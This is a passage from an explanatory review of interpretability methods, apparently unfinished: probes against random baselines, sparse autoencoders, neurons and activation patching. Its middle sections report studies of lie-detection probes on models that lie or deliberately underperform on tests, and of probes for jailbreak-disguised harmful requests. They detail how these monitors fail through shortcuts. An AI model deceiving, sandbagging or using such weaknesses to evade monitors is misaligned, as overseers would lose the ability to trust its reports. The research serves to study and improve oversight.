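A probe can detect sentiment in a BERT with random weights because the random network scrambles its input without erasing it. A sentence containing "awful" still produces somewhat different activations from one containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn from its labels which pattern goes with bad reviews. The knowledge about sentiment therefore comes from the labels, not from BERT.

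The paper distinguishes four kinds of error, which are easiest to follow with probes as examples:

- Estimation error comes from chance variation or missing corrections, as when researchers probe many layers and report the best one.
- Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. A linear probe may fail on information that the model stores in a non-linear way.
- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. If every honest answer in the training data is also obedient, a probe for honesty and a probe for obedience will get the same score.
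- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim occurs when researchers show that a probe can extract a concept and report that the network computes it.

The random BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch. Standard statistics can deal with much of the estimation error, and for mismatches the paper proposes a test against randomized networks. Researchers train the same kind of probe on $B$ randomized copies of the model and count how many do at least as well as the probe on the real one:

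$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real model, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04, which just passes the usual 0.05 threshold.

With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers beat those on the randomized copies.

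A third experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors that enter the first layer and randomized only the layers above. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers raised this slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38% by the final layer. So the trained layers added some information about location, but much of the apparent map of the world was already in the word vectors.

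A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. The researchers point out that parts of speech can largely be identified from the words themselves, and that this information remains after passing through random layers. On film reviews, the trained model's advantage also grew in later layers. Averaging over a whole sentence may have hidden some of the information BERT computes.

The paper also claims that no false findings of this kind can remain when all the weights are randomized. This is too strong, because a random network would still pass the 0.05 threshold up to one time in 20, and more often if researchers try every layer without correcting for multiple tests.

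### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can do better on a trained model than on every random network and still detect something that the model ignores. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. The tense never varied, so it gave no clue to the answer. They then probed the networks for tense using other sentences.

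The probe was right 82.8% of the time in one network, where guessing would give 50%, and 82.9% of the time in a similar network trained on sentences in mixed tenses. Its accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task. The probe couldn't have memorized individual verbs, because the verbs in its test sentences didn't appear in its training sentences.

Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 61–64%, still above chance. They also trained networks on strings of letters in which only the first letter mattered, and randomly inserted a "c" into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller internal representations kept less of this useless information, presumably because they had less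 room for it.

To find out what a model uses, researchers can remove a property from its activations and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

If $w = (1, 0)$, deleting the component of $h = (3, 2)$ along $w$ leaves $(0, 2)$. A new probe can often find the property in another direction, so the researchers repeated the process until probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Deleting any direction may harm BERT's predictions, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

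| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

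The probe easily detected where phrases start, but removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed those predictions, though six is a small sample.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important to BERT, but the last row is weak evidence for that. They had to delete 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations to remove these relations, and deleting 738 random ones was almost as destructive.

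The result for phrases came from an experiment in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it is during BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without information about where phrases start, and to 56.2% without information about where they end. Random deletions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when predicting a hidden word. The deletions also affected only the last layer, so BERT could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

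For a lie detector, it may not matter whether the model uses the information that the probe detects. A company that monitors a chatbot mostly needs the probe to predict lies, including lies that look different from those in its training data.

### Lie detectors with shortcuts of their own

The experiments with hospital tags tested whether a heat map would reveal a shortcut that the X-ray classifier had learned. A probe can learn a shortcut from its own training data even if the language model has none. TCAV, the concept-based method that detected the tags, carries the same risk because it trains a linear classifier on examples that a user picks. A gradient heat map avoids this risk because computing a gradient involves no further training.

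Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found good evidence that the probe itself can be at fault. They trained a deception probe on role-play stories, using activations from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. When they tested it on cases where a model deliberately did badly on a test, its AUC was only 0.606. A probe trained directly on the test cases reached 0.869, despite using only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. The activations therefore contained the information needed, but the first probe had put its weight on other directions, which seemed to reflect surface features of the stories.

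In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) investigated which shortcuts such probes learn. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as a normal assistant and once as a character who rejects the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. This gave 8,916 responses. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently states as a normal assistant.

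In this dataset, a probe could identify every lie just by detecting the instruction to play a character, much as a pneumonia classifier could do well by detecting which hospital an image came from. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both answers follow that instruction.

They also built three datasets where truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

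- In the likelihood test, the model sees a game in which wrong answers earn points, with many earlier wrong answers. A wrong answer then becomes more probable than the right one.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions leave it free to agree or disagree.
- In the compliance test, the model must give a sum in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

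The table shows AUCs for Llama. It has nine rows for the eight earlier probes because the researchers also adapted one of them to work on chats.

| What the probe learned from | Characters, own instructions | Characters, same instructions | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
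| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
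| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The compliance test was the most damaging. The probe trained on paired replies had an AUC of 0.032, so in almost 97% of pairs it gave the wrong answer a higher honesty score, and its scores closely tracked whether the answer used the right brackets.

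The probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the same character instructions. The same probe reached 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant instructions, so pasting answers into a context where the model didn't write them does not seem to explain the drop by itself.

The shortcut also depends on the model. With the same training data, the paired-replies probe scored 0.032 on compliance for Llama, 0.989 for Gemma 3 and 0.355 for Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.99, but scored 0.171 on characters with the same instructions. Something other than the three suspected cues must have caused this failure. Passing a fixed set of tests on one model gives little assurance that a probe will work on another.

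### Breaking the correlation

Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe is also linear and differs mainly in its training data. A third of the examples are true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and another third are negated versions. The rest are questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For instance, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, with "Yes" labeled honest even though it disobeys the instruction and is very improbable.

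A simplified probe with two inputs shows why this helps. Let $t$ be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, let $o$ be 1 for an obedient answer and −1 for a disobedient one, and let the honesty score be $w_t t + w_o o$. If every true answer in the training data is obedient, training requires only that

$$w_t + w_o > 0$$

A probe with $w_t = 0$ and $w_o = 1$ meets this condition perfectly while ignoring truth. The forced wrong answers add examples where the true answer is disobedient, and these require

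$$w_t - w_o > 0$$

Together, the two conditions mean that truth must affect a probe's score more than obedience does. With the new examples, obedience may still affect the score, but a probe can no longer rely on it alone.

Adding the forced answers raised the AUC from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance, and from 0.885 to about 0.98 on characters with the same instructions. The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance aren't surprising, since the training data targeted those cues. The results on characters are more convincing because the probe wasn't trained on any characters.

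Even so, the probe did less well on fictional characters, whose worlds are described at length in the models' training text. For the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3, its AUC was 0.693 when both answers had the same instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions, characters assigned by an instruction, and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They haven't tested the probe on long conversations in which a model gradually drifts into another character, and they expect more confounders to be found. The questions also had short factual answers that the models knew, which made the probe's task easier than detecting when a model misleads someone by leaving things out.

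### One detector or several

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception is too varied for a single probe to detect. They trained probes on pairs of examples containing the same factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. By varying the instruction to deceive, they made probes for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten datasets with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

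A general probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results, so luck inflates that figure somewhat. To check for this, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

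A harder test is to pick the right probe in advance. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases, though it beat the general probe in 12. Matching probes to an expected threat seems to help, but a probe's label is only a rough guide to what it detects.

Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instruction explained about 71% of the differences in performance among 2,000 probes, and concluded that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But the two halves of the training data differ only in the instruction, so the probes could also be detecting how the model reacts to an instruction. One of their examples fits this explanation. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson, told to protect the company's reputation, truthfully answered a question about faulty software. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive,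 while a probe for outright lies did not. The general probe may have detected that the model broke from its role by telling the truth.

Natarajan and colleagues also consider it an error for a probe to flag fiction or harmless role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag false statements when a model plays a flat-earther, because the user reads the same misinformation whatever the model's reason for writing it. No probe can satisfy both, so whoever deploys one has to decide first whether it should flag a character's false statements.

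Lies about what a model knows are even harder to detect, because a lie and an honest answer can be the same sentence. Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama that all read "I do not know the answer." Directions based on honest and deceptive characters had mostly tracked the wording of a denial, and on these identical answers their AUCs were 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions.

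The researchers then built a direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same denials written after every question. Its AUC on the identical sentences was 0.793, just above the 0.733 for the best random directions. It also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so the direction might partly reflect the topic.

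AUC also makes these detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of honest answers raised an alarm, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 10,000 honest answers and tells 10 lies. The best of these detectors would raise about 100 false alarms and catch four or five of the lies.

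## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

A probe can only detect a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so its latents, the entries in its dictionary, may include concepts nobody was looking for. Researchers can test a lie detector by counting how many lies it catches, but SAE latents are harder to check because nobody has a record of the concepts a language model uses.

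### How an SAE works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because individual neurons, the units inside a network that each compute one number, seemed too hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a combination of many neurons. SAEs are meant to recover those directions.

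Let $x$ be the model's activations at one token. The SAE computes a strength $z_j$ for each latent and then rebuilds the activations from the latents' directions $d_j$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j} z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step is called the encoder and the second the decoder. There are often dozens of times as many latents as there are numbers in $x$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize

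$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the strengths of the latents, which encourages the SAE to use only a few at a time.

Suppose $x = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The SAE can rebuild $x$ exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with a strength of 5 on the third. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$ for the first option and $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ for the second, so training favours the single latent. But the loss doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful, so a dictionary can rebuild activations well from a few latents even if the model doesn't use those directions.

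Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents instead. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

Another language model usually writes the latents' descriptions. To score a description, researchers have a scoring model use only that description to predict which passages in a new set activate the latent. If half the passages activate it, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In a version called fuzzing, the scoring model is given passages with some words marked and judges whether those words are the ones that activate the latent.

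A high score means that the description predicts when the latent is active, but the latent may still be trivial. One that responds only to the word "Tuesday" could score almost 1, although a text search would find the same word. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric of whether an SAE was working, and reported in 2023 that they had found nothing satisfactory.

### SAEs trained on random networks

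Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the 2018 saliency check to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced every trained weight
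- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector for each word every time it occurred.

They then scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well in many settings. On the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, as Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer model. So the description score seems to be less informative for larger models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

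The noise control suggests a reason. A random network still gives "cat" similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can devote a latent to "cat". The SAE can't do this in the control, where every occurrence gets a new vector. Probes could detect sentiment in a random BERT for much the same reason.

A short calculation shows why random weights needn't destroy this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $D$ contains the directions of many concepts and only a few entries of $z$ are active. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

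$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same concepts are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments the structure survived those too, and random networks sometimes seemed to make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know whether preserving the structure or making activations sparser matters more in Pythia.

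Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE may describe a random network faithfully. The network performs a simple computation that keeps different words distinguishable, and a latent for "cat" correctly describes that computation. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar objection to the saliency test, that a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit in a picture.

Unlike Guided Backpropagation's maps, the latents differed between trained and random networks, even where their average scores were similar. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. In trained networks, entropy rose from early to later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts.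 In random networks, it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way.

The SAEs therefore reflected an effect of training that the description score did not detect. But high entropy isn't proof of abstract concepts either, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

Other evidence suggests that SAEs can respond to what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues cite 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more structure about chess from trained networks than from random ones.

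### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized part of the SAE instead. They made three kinds of restricted SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide which texts activate each latent are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
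- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

If a score measures how much an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily, but in the main results it didn't. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on descriptions, compared with 0.87 for the best restricted one. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on sparse probing, which predicts a concept such as sentiment from a single latent, and 0.72 and 0.73 on causal editing.

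The causal editing test might, for example, replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

These headline figures come from different restricted SAEs, so no single restricted SAE matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters.

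| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Only the soft-frozen SAE, which scored 0.87 on descriptions, matched the trained SAE on causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had a description score above 0.7.

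The soft-frozen SAE is much less random than it sounds, because its encoder is fully trained and its directions can move a long way. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction $r$, at right angles to the direction $f$ of a real concept. It is allowed to move to $0.8r + 0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to $f$. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

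Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance that any latent can point exactly at a given concept, but a latent could still point partly towards it. When they tried a stricter limit of 0.95, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. This supports their view that the scores don't depend much on learned directions, although the encoder was still trained.

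The other two scores also have problems. An SAE with 73,728 latents will probably include a few that correlate with any given concept by chance, so picking the best one can give a good probing score. Random directions had the same advantage in tests of lie detectors.

An SAE that does nothing can still get a high editing score. On Llama-3-8B, one restricted SAE collapsed during training. It explained none of the variance in the activations and was at chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. This is probably because an edit with no effect never changes the target fact but leaves all the other facts alone, which averages to about 0.5. Small differences in editing score between other SAEs therefore mean very little.

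Repeated training runs, reported in an appendix, also qualify the claim that restricted SAEs match trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each score across two designs, two models and three layers, with three runs per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, in 21 on probing and in 20 on causal editing. But its margins over the best restricted SAE were often small. The best restricted SAE scored 0.2% to 9.5% lower on probing, and between 2.7% lower and 2.3% higher on causal editing.

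A trained SAE and a restricted one can get similar scores because the trained SAE learned little, or because the score doesn't measure what it learned. These experiments mostly support the second explanation, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Even so, a description score of 0.90 isn't evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

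### A test with known concepts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the SAE method directly on artificial data, where they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each set of activations from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were far more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%.

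An SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the directions because it learns the common ones first. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity. Missing the rest raises the average error only a little, but a rare concept such as deception may be what a safety researcher wants to find.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Heap and colleagues found that, on a smaller artificial dataset, SAEs could recover the true directions almost perfectly with the right penalty and enough latents. Korznikov and colleagues consider such tests too easy, because real SAEs have many more latents than dimensions. In their own experiments, though, TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where restricted TopK SAEs again performed almost as well as the trained one. Success on artificial data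 therefore does not guarantee success on a language model.

### Do SAEs help with practical tasks?

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown concepts by testing SAEs on tasks that simpler tools can also do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets, using either ordinary activations or a few SAE latents. They expected SAEs to help most when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts, because a probe built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn irrelevant details.

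On average, SAEs gave no advantage in any of these conditions. In the main comparison, which used ordinary data, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6% when the researchers let the SAE probes use every token in a text instead of only the last one, but fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

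One latent shows why SAE probes did badly on unfamiliar texts. Its description was "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC was 0.64, and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so the description was plausible but too broad. Another latent identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

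Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They tested probes for detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks they hadn't been trained on. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

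Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes did worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. This is better evidence of a fault in the method than any similarity between description scores, because the task has a right answer and the probes on the original activations show that the information was there.

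Smith and colleagues found another problem with average description scores, which give rare and common latents equal weight. Suppose nine latents are each active on one token in 1,000 and have a score of 0.9, while a tenth is active on one token in 10 and has a score of 0.5. The plain average is 0.86, but the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.53. Someone who looked up the active latents for an ordinary sentence would mostly see the one with the poor description.

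After these results, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to break models down completely and towards work that can help with safety now or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The stated reasons concern the needs of safety work, so the change isn't in itself evidence against SAEs.

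*Position* (2025), whose subtitle recommends using SAEs to "discover unknowns", argues that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Researchers who want to detect harmful requests already know which concept they are looking for, and with labelled examples an ordinary probe is hard to outperform. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that researchers don't already have in mind, such as an unsuspected cue that biases a model's answers. TCAV detected planted hospital tags only when someone thought to test for them, so a tool that suggests concepts to test would be valuable.

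Some evidence supports this use. SAEs helped Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues learned from one latent that the computer-generated texts in a dataset tended to end with a full stop, while the human ones tended to end with a space. But an ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, and Smith and colleagues think they could have found the formatting difference without SAEs, given more time.

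An SAE still has a practical advantage here, because it splits the difference between two sets of texts into many separate suggestions, while an ordinary probe gives only one combined direction. A wrong suggestion does less harm than a faulty monitor, since researchers can test it and move on. Heat maps are also most useful as sources of suggestions. Fully trained SAEs have not yet been compared with restricted ones in this role. If a frozen SAE suggested as many real cues as a trained one, training the dictionary would add little. Researchers can count the correct suggestions by auditing models with hidden behaviours.

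### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computations with as few components as SAEs do. Neurons are also part of the model, so finding them doesn't require training a second network whose results can vary between runs. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents.

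In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

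Cammarata thinks much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that grow to cover related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated. But whether a neuron seems to have one job or several also depends heavily on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and the percentages as rough.

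In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in another Qwen model increased its loss by only 2.9%. Descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would be active in a passage, compared with random text. Soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as trained ones on this kind of score, so it would be weak evidence alone. Two other tests were harder to pass. In one, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, they used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

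Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The inputs look unrelated, but the output is the same. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John, so descriptions can fail for neurons as they do for latents.

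Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

A whole model may be hard to understand even if its neurons are readable, because so many of them are active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a perfect description, nobody could read all the descriptions for a single token.

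Interpreting either SAE latents or neurons also assumes that a direction in a model's activations has a stable meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that makes a language model do one of four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. This shows that a description based on one strength may be wrong at another, although Hewitt built the vector deliberately and ordinary latents or neurons may not behave the same way. A neuron also adds a fixed direction at varying strengths, so switching from SAEs to neurons doesn't avoid the problem.

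## Interventions on a model's internal activations

A researcher who has found a promising neuron, latent or probe direction still has to show that the model uses it. The most direct way is to change the corresponding activations while the model runs and measure the change in its output. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar to a model's input when they swapped side markers between X-rays. Interventions answer part of the criticism of heat maps because they measure an effect instead of inferring one from a gradient. But an altered model may work differently from an unaltered one, so the measured effect can still be misleading.

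### Activation patching

To find out which parts of a language model recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, researchers can run it on a second prompt that names an invented tower and copy in one part's activations from the original prompt. The usual measure is the score for the right answer minus the score for a wrong one, such as Paris minus Rome. If this preference is 4 on the original prompt, 0 on the altered prompt and 3 after patching, the patch has restored

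$$\frac{3-0}{4-0} = 75\%$$

of it. The scores are logarithmic, so a preference of 4 means that the model considers Paris about 55 times as likely as Rome, and a preference of 3 means about 20 times.

The choice of altered prompt determines what the experiment can find. If the second prompt is about the Colosseum, both prompts are questions about a landmark's location. A part of the model that only detects questions of this kind will have much the same activations in both runs, so patching it won't change the answer, even if the model needs that part to answer.

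Kevin Wang and colleagues used patching to propose a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave some milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". It consists mainly of attention heads, units that each compute their own set of attention weights. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) summarizes how it works. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, John. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name, Mary, and copy it to the end of the sentence.

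### The gradient shortcut

Patching every part of a large model separately takes a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If $P$ is the preference for the right answer and $a$ is the activation of one part,

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}})\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken on the altered prompt. This is gradient times input with a different baseline, and it has the same weakness when the output stops responding to an activation.

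Suppose the preference $P$ rises linearly from 0 to 4 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and that $a$ is 0 on the altered prompt and 2 on the original. Patching the original activation into the altered run raises $P$ by 4. The gradient at $a=0$ is 4, so the estimate is $2 \times 4 = 8$, twice the real effect. Patching the altered activation into the original run lowers $P$ by 4, but the gradient at $a=2$ is zero, so the estimate is zero. Averaging the gradient along the path and multiplying by the change in $a$, as Integrated Gradients does, gives the correct effect size of 4.

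János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that attribution patching misses important parts of language models. An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token barely responds to small changes, so its gradient is close to zero. A part's direct effect on the output can also nearly cancel its effect through later layers, and a small error in the gradient can then make the method miss that part entirely.

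A sensible compromise is to use gradients to shortlist components and patching to check them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to study how a four-billion-parameter Qwen model chooses between short-term and long-term options. Both methods pointed to the attention in layer 24, even though they used different sets of prompts. Probes for the same preference were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but adding a direction to the activations changed the model's choices most at layers 19 to 22. So the layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the best place to intervene.

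### Tracing an answer through the model

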